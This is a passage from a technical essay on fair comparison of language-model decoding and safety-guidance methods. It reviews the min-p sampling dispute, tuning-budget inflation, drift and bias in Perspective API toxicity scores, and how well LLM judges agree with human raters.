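In the original four-token example, the most likely adjective has a probability of 0.50. With a fraction of 0.2, the cutoff is 0.10, so min-p removes the insult at 0.05 and keeps all three adjectives. If the top token had a probability of 0.90, the cutoff would be 0.18 and no other token could pass. Min-p is therefore stricter when the top token is more likely. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a fantasy story, where a new character could have many names, but once the character has been named, the model should get the name right.

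The effect of the fraction, f, depends on whether the decoder applies the temperature, T, before or after it truncates. If it applies the temperature first, a token passes when its original probability is at least f^T times the top token's. With f = 0.1, the required ratio is 0.1 at T = 1 but only 0.001 at T = 3. If it truncates first, the ratio stays at 0.1 at every temperature. The same f and T can therefore produce very different samplers in different software.

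### The original evidence

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, selected *Turning Up the Heat* for an oral presentation in 2025. The paper claims that min-p improves the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Its evidence came from benchmarks, judgments by a language model, and human ratings.

The next table shows Mistral 7B's accuracy on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Basic sampling uses only a temperature, with no truncation.

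| Sampler | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 29.6% | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k | 30.6% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

Min-p clearly loses less accuracy than the other samplers as the temperature rises. But greedy decoding, which needs no truncation, solved 39.4% of the problems, more than any sampler in the table. Someone who only wanted correct answers would have no reason to use T = 1.5, so min-p's advantage matters only if the higher temperature has another benefit, such as more varied text.

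For the human ratings, Llama 3 70B wrote short stories at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Each sampler had a "low diversity" and a "high diversity" setting, and 54 participants rated the quality and diversity of three stories per condition on a scale from 1 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues originally reported that min-p scored higher than top-p in all settings and that the difference was statistically significant.

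### The omitted scores and the twelve tests

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined this evidence and found that the original paper had left out participants' scores for basic sampling, which were one third of the total. Nguyen and colleagues later added them to the results table.

The significance claim came from a single test that pooled all the conditions. In the low-diversity condition, top-p used p = 0.1, which usually leaves only one or a few tokens to choose from, so its three stories were nearly alike. In the published results, min-p led top-p by an average of 3.2 points in the low-diversity condition and 0.4 points in the high-diversity one, so about 90% of the pooled lead came from a comparison with a poorly chosen top-p setting. Basic sampling scored higher than min-p on four of the six low-diversity measures.

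Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested the high-diversity condition separately for each combination of temperature, rating and rival sampler. The table shows each test's p-value, which is the probability that min-p would lead by at least the observed margin if it were no better.

| Rating and rival | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, basic | 0.370 | 0.260 | 0.001 |
| Quality, top-p | 0.023 | 0.121 | 0.025 |
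| Diversity, basic | 0.378 | 0.034 | 0.201 |
| Diversity, top-p | 0.006 | 0.078 | 0.195 |

Five of the 12 p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. But even with no real differences, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of producing at least one value that low. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Only min-p's lead in quality over basic sampling at T = 3 meets that threshold.

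These results undermine the claim of consistent superiority, but they do not show that the samplers are equally good. The Bonferroni correction can miss real differences. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, and five p-values were below 0.05, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. This excess is weaker evidence than it looks because the tests use the same participants and the same min-p stories, so they are not independent. Still, the ratings are compatible with a small advantage for min-p.

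Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest a stricter test, in which min-p counts as consistently better only if all 12 comparisons are significant. That fits the wording of the original claim, but few methods could pass. If a method were truly better in every comparison and each independent test had an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, all 12 would be significant only 7% of the time.

Both analyses have a more basic weakness because every participant read the same three stories for each condition. The tests therefore show whether other readers would rate those stories similarly, but not whether new stories from the same sampler would be as good. Basic sampling provides a rough check on how much the choice of stories matters, because it has no truncation setting and should perform equally well in both diversity conditions. At T = 1, its ratings in the two conditions differed by 0.41 for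 quality and 0.58 for diversity. Both differences were larger than min-p's average lead over top-p in the high-diversity condition.

The participants' written comments did not clearly favor min-p either. Schaeffer and colleagues classified them and found that more people preferred basic sampling than min-p, and that min-p was only slightly ahead of top-p.

### Why the number of settings matters

A method's tuning budget is the number of settings that researchers try before reporting its best result. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, in the creative-writing test judged by a language model, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as basic sampling. A larger budget may uncover a setting that really is better, but it also gives the method more chances of a lucky score.

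Trying more settings raises a method's best score on average through luck alone. Suppose all settings of a method are equally good, and their measured scores differ only by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. With two settings, the average gap between the scores is 2/√π, or 1.13 points. The better score is on average half that gap, or 0.56 points, above the true value. The gain keeps growing with more settings, but ever more slowly.

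| Settings tried | Average gain of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

A researcher who tries ten settings of a new method and two of an equally good old one will therefore find that the new method leads by about one point on average. The new method will win 83% of the time, because it has ten of the 12 scores and each is equally likely to be the highest. The average lead is smaller when the errors are correlated, for instance because all settings are tested on the same questions, and a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

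In the min-p benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues ran Mistral 7B on GSM8K with five min-p fractions from 0.3 to 0.7 at three temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0, for 15 combinations. The accuracies average 41.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the best is 44.1%. If the combinations differed only by noise, the best of 15 would be about 2.1 points above the average, close to the actual 2.4. Greedy decoding scores 39.4%, so the average improvement is 2.3 points and the best is 4.7. The average is probably the better estimate of how much min-p helps.

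In the creative-writing test, GPT-4 Turbo compared each sampler's output with that of basic sampling at T = 1, so a sampler as good as that baseline would win about 50% of the time. The published list has 17 runs with min-p, 9 with top-p and 2 with basic sampling. Four of the nine top-p runs were at T = 1.5, where top-p won 0% to 24% of comparisons, so only five top-p runs had a realistic chance of doing well.

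Min-p's best win rate was 56.5%, at T = 1.5 with a fraction of 0.1. The list also includes another run, apparently a repeat with a different random seed, which won 52.9%. After adjusting for text length, the first run scored 58.1%, and the repeat scored 53.8%, slightly below top-p's best result of 54.7%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so chance could explain the drop and much of the original lead.

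Selective reporting can add to the advantage. For T = 1, the original paper reported win rates of 52.0% for min-p and 50.1% for top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that another min-p setting had scored 50.1% and another top-p setting 50.4%, so the paper had reported the higher min-p score and the lower top-p score. The later version gives 50.4% for top-p. The change is much smaller than the margin of error, and neither version supports a difference between the samplers at that temperature.

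### A sweep with equal budgets

Schaeffer and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison on GSM8K. They used nine models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after instruction training, and tested 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They chose six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p, and ran every combination with three random seeds. Each of these samplers therefore had 186 combinations of temperature and truncation, and basic sampling had 31. The sweep and a later repeat together took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors.

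To equalize the budgets, the researchers first averaged each combination's scores over the three seeds. For every budget from 1 to 100 combinations, they then drew that many at random for each sampler and kept the sampler's best score. They repeated each draw 150 times and averaged the results. The resulting curve shows how good a sampler is likely to look after a given amount of tuning. Basic sampling has too few combinations for the largest budgets. In a second analysis, the researchers subtracted the best score of any other sampler from min-p's best score at the same budget.

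Min-p had no general advantage. In a blog post, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 model versions and that top-p did better on the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the sweep had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues reran it with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p now scored higher on two models, the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

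The sweep is good evidence that min-p does not raise the best accuracy most models can reach on GSM8K. However, samplers have little room to differ on this task. Many of the models did best at low temperatures, where truncation has little effect, and at T = 0 all four samplers become greedy decoding. If greedy decoding is close to the best choice, every sampler can reach roughly the same maximum. The sweep also measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether min-p gives more varied answers at the same accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues write that more research is needed to show that all samplers perform alike after equal tuning.

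### The authors' replies

Nguyen and colleagues met their critics twice and made several corrections. They added the omitted ratings and withdrew a claim that min-p was used in 54,000 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, with 1.1 million stars (a measure of popularity). The figure came from a search for the method's name that returned many false matches. Three of the four conference reviewers had praised this apparent popularity.

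Min-p's developers defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures by saying that users commonly pick a temperature and keep it. They also say they chose each method's settings from published results and common recommendations. A fixed-temperature comparison is useful to someone who has already decided to use T = 2. But T = 2 changes the output much less with a strict min-p cutoff than with basic sampling, so the same temperature is not an equally strong intervention for both. Someone free to choose both the temperature and the cutoff needs to compare the best results each sampler can give.

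One of their analyses does use equal numbers of settings, with 20 combinations each for min-p and top-p, tested with Mistral 7B on GSM8K. Min-p generally offered a better trade-off between accuracy and the variety of correct solutions. That trade-off is more relevant to their main claim than accuracy alone, and the critics' sweep does not contradict this result. However, the analysis covers only one model, and the top-p results were clustered closely together, so the 20 combinations explored less of top-p's possible range than of min-p's.

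Nguyen and colleagues also ran a second human study after discovering that the software in the first applied temperature after truncation, which weakens the differences between truncation methods at high temperatures. They switched to software that applies temperature first, recruited new participants, used one complete story per condition and told participants to penalize incoherence. The table shows the average quality and diversity scores, in that order.

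| Sampler and setting | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 7.4 / 6.7 | 1.0 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 1.1 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 6.7 / 6.2 | 7.4 / 7.0 | 1.2 / 1.3 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 7.6 / 7.0 | 7.5 / 7.1 | 5.8 / 5.9 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 7.2 / 6.5 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 1.1 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 7.3 / 6.6 | 6.0 / 7.8 | 1.3 / 1.3 |

At T = 3, min-p with a fraction of 0.1 still produced readable stories, while top-p did not. Nguyen and colleagues say this confirms min-p's main advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the same sampler scored higher on both quality and diversity at T = 1, so nobody seeking either would choose T = 3. Both points are correct. Min-p tolerates a wider range of temperatures, but its best quality score was 7.6, only slightly higher than the 7.4 for each of the other two samplers, with standard errors of about 0.25.

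The case for min-p's greater diversity depends largely on one disputed number. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the raw data give a diversity score of 5.8, not 7.8, for min-p with a fraction of 0.05 at T = 2. This correction would reduce min-p's lead over top-p's best diversity score from 0.8 points to 0.1, because min-p's best score would then be the 7.1 reported for a fraction of 0.1. The later version of the min-p paper still prints 7.8. It also gives identical min-p accuracies on GSM8K for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters at three high temperatures, which looks like a copying error.

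The change of software does not fully explain why the two studies differ. Basic sampling truncates nothing, so the order of the steps should not affect it, yet its quality score at T = 3 fell from about 6.8 in the first study to 1.0 in the second. The new instructions and longer stories may account for some of the drop. The first study's software may also have applied some truncation by default, even to basic sampling.

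The later version no longer says that min-p scored consistently higher in the first study, but it still concludes that min-p is better in both quality and diversity. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, writes that conferences have rejected the critics' rebuttal several times and that ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, referred it for an ethics review over possible "insinuations of misconduct". This is one side's account, but readers can check the critics' main statistical points against the published data.

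Schaeffer also argues that the dispute affects later research. A prize-winning 2025 paper on how similar language models' answers are tried using min-p to increase variety, but 81% of response pairs remained highly similar, and the paper concluded that the remedy must come from training. Schaeffer objects that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity. There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that it does, because at a fixed temperature, removing the least likely tokens and rescaling the rest always reduces the entropy of the next-token distribution, unless there is nothing to remove. Min-p can add variety only by making a higher temperature usable.

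### What equal budgets leave unsettled

Giving each method the same number of tries does not guarantee a fair test, because the result also depends on the range of settings the tries are drawn from. The min-p paper reports results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K at eight temperatures from 0 to 3. If one of these temperatures is drawn at random, the average accuracy is 64.7% for min-p with a fraction of 0.05 and 58.2% for top-p with p = 0.9. If the draw includes only the five temperatures up to 1, the averages are 83.6% and 83.5%. With a budget of one try each, min-p is therefore far ahead over the full range and practically tied over the narrower one. With enough tries, the samplers would look about equally good in either range, since their best scores are 85.1% and 84.9%.

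Methods also have different numbers of settings. Basic sampling has only a temperature, and 31 tries cover the whole grid used by Schaeffer and colleagues but only one sixth of the grid for min-p. Equal budgets can therefore leave the more complicated method less thoroughly tuned. Testing every combination instead gives that method six times as many chances of a lucky score. Min-p with a fraction of 0 is basic sampling, so the best possible min-p setting can never be worse than basic sampling, and with enough noisy measurements min-p will usually appear better. Counting settings also ignores how much they differ, since top-p values of 0.98 and 0.99 are hardly separate attempts.

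A method that works without tuning deserves credit for that, but a comparison of best scores gives it none. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) introduced a method whose only setting is the temperature. It adds up the squares of all the next-token probabilities and keeps the tokens whose probability is at least that sum. In the four-token example, the sum is 0.365, so only the most likely adjective remains.

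Tan and colleagues averaged accuracy over temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. With Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, p-less sampling scored 26.7%, compared with 25.6% for min-p and 21.0% for top-p at their default settings. Schaeffer points out that top-p reached 26.4%, at p = 0.4, in Tan and colleagues' own wider search, and sees the same mistake as in the min-p paper. P-less sampling's advantage over top-p in average accuracy is therefore only 0.3 percentage points for a user who can tune top-p on the task, but 5.7 points for one who cannot.

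Much of this advantage comes from high temperatures, so the range again matters. In a creative-writing test at T = 1, Llama 2 7B had a win rate of 55.1% with p-less sampling and 62.1% with top-p. At T = 2, the win rates were 65.6% and 0%. The test had only 100 prompts, so the difference at T = 1 could be chance, but it is not evidence that p-less sampling is the better default at ordinary temperatures.

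Testing many settings can also show how much tuning matters. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports GSM8K accuracies between about 74% and 79% for every combination of temperature and truncation it tested, with temperatures from 1 to 10. A user who picked the worst combination would therefore lose only about five points. In a separate human comparison, participants preferred min-k in 75 cases and a rival sampler in 67, a difference that was not significant. Min-k's main advantage may therefore be that poorly chosen settings reduce accuracy only slightly.

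Such tolerance would be valuable in a safety method, because developers cannot retune the method for every model and kind of prompt. RAD lacks it, at least across models. A β that worked well for GPT-2 Large was too weak for LLaMA 65B, and comparing each model's best-tuned result would hide this.

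## The closing of Perspective API and the choice of who scores harm

Comparing two methods can be unfair even when their tuning budgets are equal if the harm score changes between their tests. The toxicity figures for RAD, TIDE and the GPT-2 temperature experiments came from Perspective API, a free online service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with migration. From January 2027, nobody will be able to score a new method with Perspective and add it to an existing trade-off curve.

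### What the score means

Perspective scores a short text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The score expresses the classifier's confidence that the text is toxic, not the severity of the text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily more offensive than one that scores 0.5.

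Even as a measure of confidence, the score is hard to interpret. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Jigsaw normalized the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If the scores were perfectly accurate for such a dataset, a score of 0.7 would mean a 70% probability that a text is toxic, or odds of 7 to 3. But if only 1% of a language model's outputs are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 7/3 × 1/99, or a probability of about 2.3%.

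Researchers adopted Perspective because it was free, fast and easy to use, and Google's backing gave it credibility. Benchmarks such as RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, a broad test suite for language models, then built it in, so anyone who wanted comparable results had to use it too. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data and 50 to study online discussion. Another 83 compared it with other classifiers, and 18 were critiques.

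Many of the claims went beyond what the tool could support. Some researchers used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, which are different things. On tweets from members of the US Congress, Perspective's agreement with human judgments of incivility reached an F1 score of only 0.33 at the best possible cutoff. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

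### Why old and new scores do not mix

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without announcing every update or letting users choose an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring unchanged texts. The published scores for RealToxicityPrompts dated from 2020 or earlier, and when the prompts were rescored in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The researchers describe this as a 49% decrease, although the counts imply 46%.

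Many of the changes corrected mistakes. The score for the opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, while scores for some prompts with obscene compound words rose above 0.5 for the first time. The newer scores were probably better, but they could not be compared with the old ones.

Rescoring also changed published rankings. In HELM, which was only about six months old, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd (first is least toxic) because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. This small drop moved it 12 places because the models ranked 17th to 34th after rescoring all had shares between 8.3% and 10.1%.

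Decoding methods had the same problem. The original evaluation of UDDIA, a 2022 method, compared its results with older methods' scores from an earlier paper. Rescoring the same saved text with the newer version of Perspective lowered UDDIA's average maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. The older methods' scores also fell, and when all the scores came from the same version, UDDIA compared less favorably with most of those methods than it had originally.

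The scores drifted unevenly. Deng and Raffel queried Perspective for RAD in May and June 2023, and *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) reran the evaluation a year later. With k = 20, average maximum toxicity was within 0.001 of the original result at all seven strengths. The later paper also varied the strength of DExperts, which the RAD paper had tested at only one setting. On 1,000 prompts, a faster version of RAD had a better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity than DExperts, so RAD's advantage probably did not come only from a poorly chosen DExperts setting.

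A trade-off curve is especially vulnerable to changes in the scorer when harm means a score above a fixed cutoff. Suppose 10% of texts score above 0.50 at a weak setting, including 4% between 0.50 and 0.55. At a strong setting, 2% score above 0.50, including 0.5% in that range. The stronger setting reduces measured harm by a factor of 5. Now suppose an update lowers every score by 0.05. Rescoring both sets of outputs puts 6% and 1.5% above the cutoff, a reduction by a factor of 4. Comparing the old result for the weak setting with the new result for the strong one gives 10% and 1.5%, a reduction by a factor of 6.7.

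A cutoff can mislead even without drift. A text whose score falls from 0.55 to 0.45 is no longer counted as toxic, but one whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.55 still is. Average scores or results at several cutoffs would show both changes.

Scores from different years therefore belong on the same curve only if researchers have saved the outputs and rescore them all with the same version of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will let developers compare new classifiers with Perspective on the same texts. The archive doesn't include scores for the outputs of new decoding methods, so after the closure, researchers comparing a new method with RAD will have to run a different classifier on both methods' outputs.

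### When the guide and the grader share mistakes

A scorer that makes mistakes can still rank strength settings correctly. Let h be the true share of harmful texts, t the share of harmful texts that the scorer flags, and f the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. The measured harm rate is

m = th + f(1 − h) = f + (t − f)h.

If t and f are the same at every strength and t is larger than f, measured harm rises and falls with true harm, but by less. For example, if t is 90% and f is 1%, stronger guidance that cuts true harm from 10% to 0.2% cuts measured harm only from 9.9% to 1.2%. That is a 50-fold improvement measured as about 8-fold. At the strong setting, about 85% of the flagged texts are false alarms.

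Welbl and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They reduced its toxicity by filtering the training data, rejecting toxic outputs and using PPLM, separately and in combination. At least three people rated each of 300 texts per setting. After strong detoxification, most texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 were not toxic according to the raters, and false alarms became more common as the intervention got stronger. Perspective and the raters still ranked the methods in broadly the same order.

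The ranking can fail when t or f changes with strength. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) similarly argues that, in research on online discussions, a labeler can agree better with people overall and still get a relationship wrong if its errors vary across the things being compared. The paper compares seven language models and 14 classifier settings with human labels. The language models tended to mistake addressing someone as "you" for toxicity. If one of them guided decoding and also graded the results, stronger guidance could lower the measured harm just by making "you" rarer.

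RAD has a weaker form of this overlap. Jigsaw released the comments used to train RAD's reward model and also made Perspective, which scored RAD's output. The two models are different, but they probably make some of the same mistakes because their training labels are likely to follow similar rating instructions. Deng and Raffel noted a more direct overlap in a separate test of positive and negative sentiment, where two rival methods had used the grading classifier during training.

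Changing the grader does not always remove its overlap with the methods being graded. Perspective may have favored TIDE, which queries it during generation. TIDE's lead over RAD on GPT-2 Large shrank when TIDE's developers switched from Perspective to Detoxify, but Detoxify may have favored RAD, because Detoxify and RAD's reward model were both trained on Jigsaw's public competition data.

In the value-filtering study, the same Llama model labeled the training data and judged the results. Einbinder and colleagues revised the judge's instructions by hand to improve its agreement with people. They agreed with its verdict on 256 of 280 responses (91.4%). One instruction tells the judge to count any response with an explicit slur as unsafe, even if the response condemns the word. A filter trained on these labels can therefore raise its safety score by avoiding harmless explanations of offensive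 language.

The 24 disagreements could greatly change the estimated share of unsafe responses. Suppose the judge had called half of the 280 responses safe and half unsafe, with 12 disagreements in each half. On HH-RLHF, the share it called unsafe fell from 16% with the base model to 4% at α = 0.65. With the same error rates, the true share would have fallen from about 22% to 12%. If all 24 disagreements were instead harmless responses that the judge had called unsafe, the true share would have fallen from about 13% to 3%. Both calculations assume that filtering did not change how often the judge's verdicts were wrong, which is doubtful because the filter learned from the same judge.

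### Errors on dialect and minority groups

Some of Perspective's mistakes concerned particular groups of people. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Welbl and colleagues found the word "gay" in 30.2% of the texts from their most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5. The classifier also missed abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. They say outsiders cannot trace the causes of these errors because Jigsaw did not document who rated the training comments.

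Dialect had a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in African American English and in white-aligned English as prompts. With the most heavily filtered model, 22% of the African American English prompts and 14% of the white-aligned prompts led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic. Human raters found no such gap, with average toxicity of 0.02 for African American English and 0.04 for white-aligned English. They rated only 100 texts per group, so they could have missed a small difference.

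Strong guidance can magnify such a bias, as best-of-n does. If RAD's reward model scored a harmless continuation 0.05 lower because it contained "gay", β = 100 would reduce the odds of choosing the word by a factor of about 150. If the grader had the same bias, the result would look like an improvement in safety.

Measures of text quality may not reveal the damage. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that accept every text with a probability of at least ε. Such a filter leaves each text with at least ε times its original probability. For a text of n tokens, the average of −ln(probability) per token therefore rises by at most −(ln ε)/n. With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is 0.046 nats, or less than a 5% increase in perplexity, even if the filter rejects 99% of texts about women and accepts everything else.

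### What can replace Perspective

Researchers already use several alternatives. *CausalDetox* (2026), for example, measures toxicity with Detoxify, which anyone can download and keep at the same version. But Detoxify covers seven languages to Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its model name always refers to the latest version, so its scores could drift as Perspective's did.

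Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as input along with the text, so researchers can define harm themselves. Changing the policy can change the scores as much as changing the model, so researchers need to publish both. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures.

General-purpose language models can also score harm. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used one to rate posts about immigration from 1 to 5, to measure severity rather than likelihood. Newer classifiers can be more accurate than Perspective. In *Optimus* (2025), Perspective had an average F1 score of 70% on toxic conversations, and OpenAI's moderation service had 74.5%. The researchers' own classifiers, based on Llama 2, scored higher than both.

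Judges' agreement with people varies a great deal by subject. It is usually expressed as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

In *Chain of Risk* (2026), kappa between language model judges and three human annotators was 0.71 for models' written reasoning and 0.74 for their final responses. Both values were at least as high as the agreement among the annotators, though the sample had only 80 items. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge with two experts on 100 mental health conversations. Agreement was 78% to 87%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

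High agreement can give a low kappa when most items belong to one category. If a judge and an expert each call 88% of conversations harmful, they will agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, by chance. Actual agreement of 87% then gives a kappa of 0.38. On the balanced sample in the value-filtering study, chance agreement was 50%, so 91.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.83.

A judge's good agreement on one sample may not carry over to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges could perform close to chance when the attack, the model or the type of harm changed. Guidance also changes the text that a judge scores, so a check on the base model's responses is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy at high guidance strength.

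The safest approach is to combine a fixed scorer with human ratings. If researchers use a downloadable model and record its version and prompt, they can score every strength setting the same way, and others can repeat the test years later. A fixed model will miss new slurs and coded language as they emerge, but researchers who save the generated text can rescore all of it when a better version appears. The human ratings show how often the scorer is wrong at each strength setting.

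The same number of ratings gives a more precise estimate if researchers choose the texts carefully. Suppose a scorer flags 2% of a method's outputs, half of the flagged texts are harmful, and 0.1% of the others are harmful too. The true harm rate is then about 1.1%. Rating 600 randomly chosen outputs would estimate it with a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. Rating 300 flagged and 300 unflagged outputs, and weighting each group by its actual share, would reduce the standard error to 0.19 points. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the unflagged group, so extra ratings are most useful there.

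## What the cases require of a fair comparison

Scoring every output with the same classifier makes harm rates comparable, but each rate still applies only to the strength setting at which it was measured. All the cases have this problem, but they differ in what the setting means, which downsides the researchers measured and how many settings they tried.

| Case | Strength setting | Costs measured | Settings tested |
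|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | β | Perplexity, diversity | 14 for RAD, 1 for each rival |
| Lower temperature | T | Variety, coherence | 2 to 6 in most studies |
| Value filter | α, with λ, r* and w for its rivals | Helpfulness, similarity | 5 per method |
| CARE | α for contrastive decoding, β for ARGS | Win rate, waiting time | 5 and 3 |
| Best-of-n | n | KL divergence, computation | A wide range of n |
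| Min-p (creative writing) | Cutoff and temperature | None (scored on win rate) | 17 for min-p, 9 for top-p, 2 for basic sampling |

The strength settings have no common unit, so a fair procedure has to compare methods by their effects.

### Choose the range by its effect

A range of strengths is wide enough if the output is almost the same as the base model's at the weakest setting and has visibly broken down at the strongest. The ratio between the largest and smallest values is a poor guide to this. In the value-filtering experiment, the five values of λ for controlled decoding spanned a factor of 50 and the five values of w for ARGS spanned a factor of 2,000, but this does not mean that the researchers explored ARGS more thoroughly.

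If the range of strength settings tested ends too early, it can miss a method's best setting or the point where the method starts to fail. This may have happened with ARGS in the CARE experiments and with RAD in its original sweep.

Borrowing a range of strengths from another method is also risky. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compares activation steering methods, which edit the numbers passing between a model's layers, as DeStein does. It took its ranges from the paper on one method, ODESteer, using 20 to 23 for the model Falcon-7B and 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B. It used the same ranges for rival methods and added only a strength of 1, so it tested nothing between 1 and 20 on Falcon-7B. Yet it found that the best strength depends on the method as well as the model.

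*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) shows how to choose a range of settings by their effect on the text. It compares ordinary language models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce text that a second network cannot distinguish from real text. At one end of the range, it matches the diversity of the GANs' text to that of the ordinary model's. At the other end, for real news text, the output is so repetitive that a new model trained on it does no better than one based only on word frequencies.

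The strength of some methods can be measured in a common unit. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) matches several methods by the angle through which they turn a model's activations, from 0° to 180°. For decoding methods, the unit could be KL divergence per token. A researcher could first test the model with no guidance, then start at a low strength and double it until the text becomes incoherent, and finally add settings wherever harm or side effects change quickly.

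### Run the controls and the cheap baselines

A zero-strength control runs a method's full procedure with its guidance switched off. The CARE experiments included this control but the RAD experiments did not, so only the CARE results separate the effect of guidance from that of the rest of the procedure. The control can differ a lot from ordinary sampling from the base model, as with ARGS, which becomes greedy decoding at w = 0, or it can match it, as when a method chooses at random among n responses.

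A second control keeps the strength but removes the information that guides the intervention. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of steering two Gemma 2 models toward a chosen concept. It also tested a steering direction built from randomly divided training examples, which had no systematic connection to the concept. Reward-guided decoding could be tested similarly by shuffling the reward scores among the candidate tokens at each step. If harm fell just as much with shuffled scores, the reduction would come from disturbing the text and not from the reward model's judgment. This could happen at high strengths, since incoherent text seldom contains usable instructions for doing harm.

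The temperature sweep tests whether a method is worth its complexity. Caccia and colleagues collected published scores for four GANs on an artificial task where the true distribution of text was known. The score measured how improbable the generated text was under that distribution, so lower was better. The GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74, all better than an ordinary language model's 9.40 at T = 1. But lowering the temperature, without retraining, improved the ordinary model's score to 5.50 at T = 0.4 and 4.58 at T = 0.001, both better than any of the GANs.

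Those scores don't measure diversity, and a model at T = 0.001 produces almost the same text every time. Caccia and colleagues therefore swept the temperature of both kinds of model and plotted quality against diversity. The ordinary models had the better trade-off throughout. Neither the RAD paper nor the value-filtering paper includes such a sweep of the base model.

A written instruction is another baseline that is easy to run. Yang and colleagues found that no activation-steering method beat a prompt at expressing the target concept without causing more side effects on average. A safety study could test a short instruction to avoid harmful content, with several wordings as its settings.

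### Equalize the tuning and separate the data

Every method should get the same number of tries, because the best of many noisy scores is inflated by luck, as the min-p dispute showed. The count should include settings that the researchers discarded. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* ran the ARGS baseline at only one weight on each benchmark, 0.5 on four of them and 1.0 on the fifth, but varied the threshold of its own method. Its results cannot show whether ARGS would have come closer at another weight.

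Unequal tuning matters less when the method with fewer trials wins. Caccia and colleagues gave their own GAN 300 tuning trials and the ordinary language model 50. The ordinary model still performed better, so extra tuning cannot explain its lead.

Researchers also need to choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated the value filter on separate data, but the CARE researchers apparently did not use separate data to choose their settings. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method using their full evaluation set, and they acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.

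Publishing the whole trade-off curve only partly solves the problem. Suppose 20 settings all have a true harm rate of 5% and the same helpfulness. With 500 prompts per setting and independent errors, the lowest measured rate would average about 3.2%. A curve drawn through only the best-looking points would show an improvement that does not exist. Choosing the points on one set of prompts and measuring them again on another removes this bias.

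### Compare at the same cost

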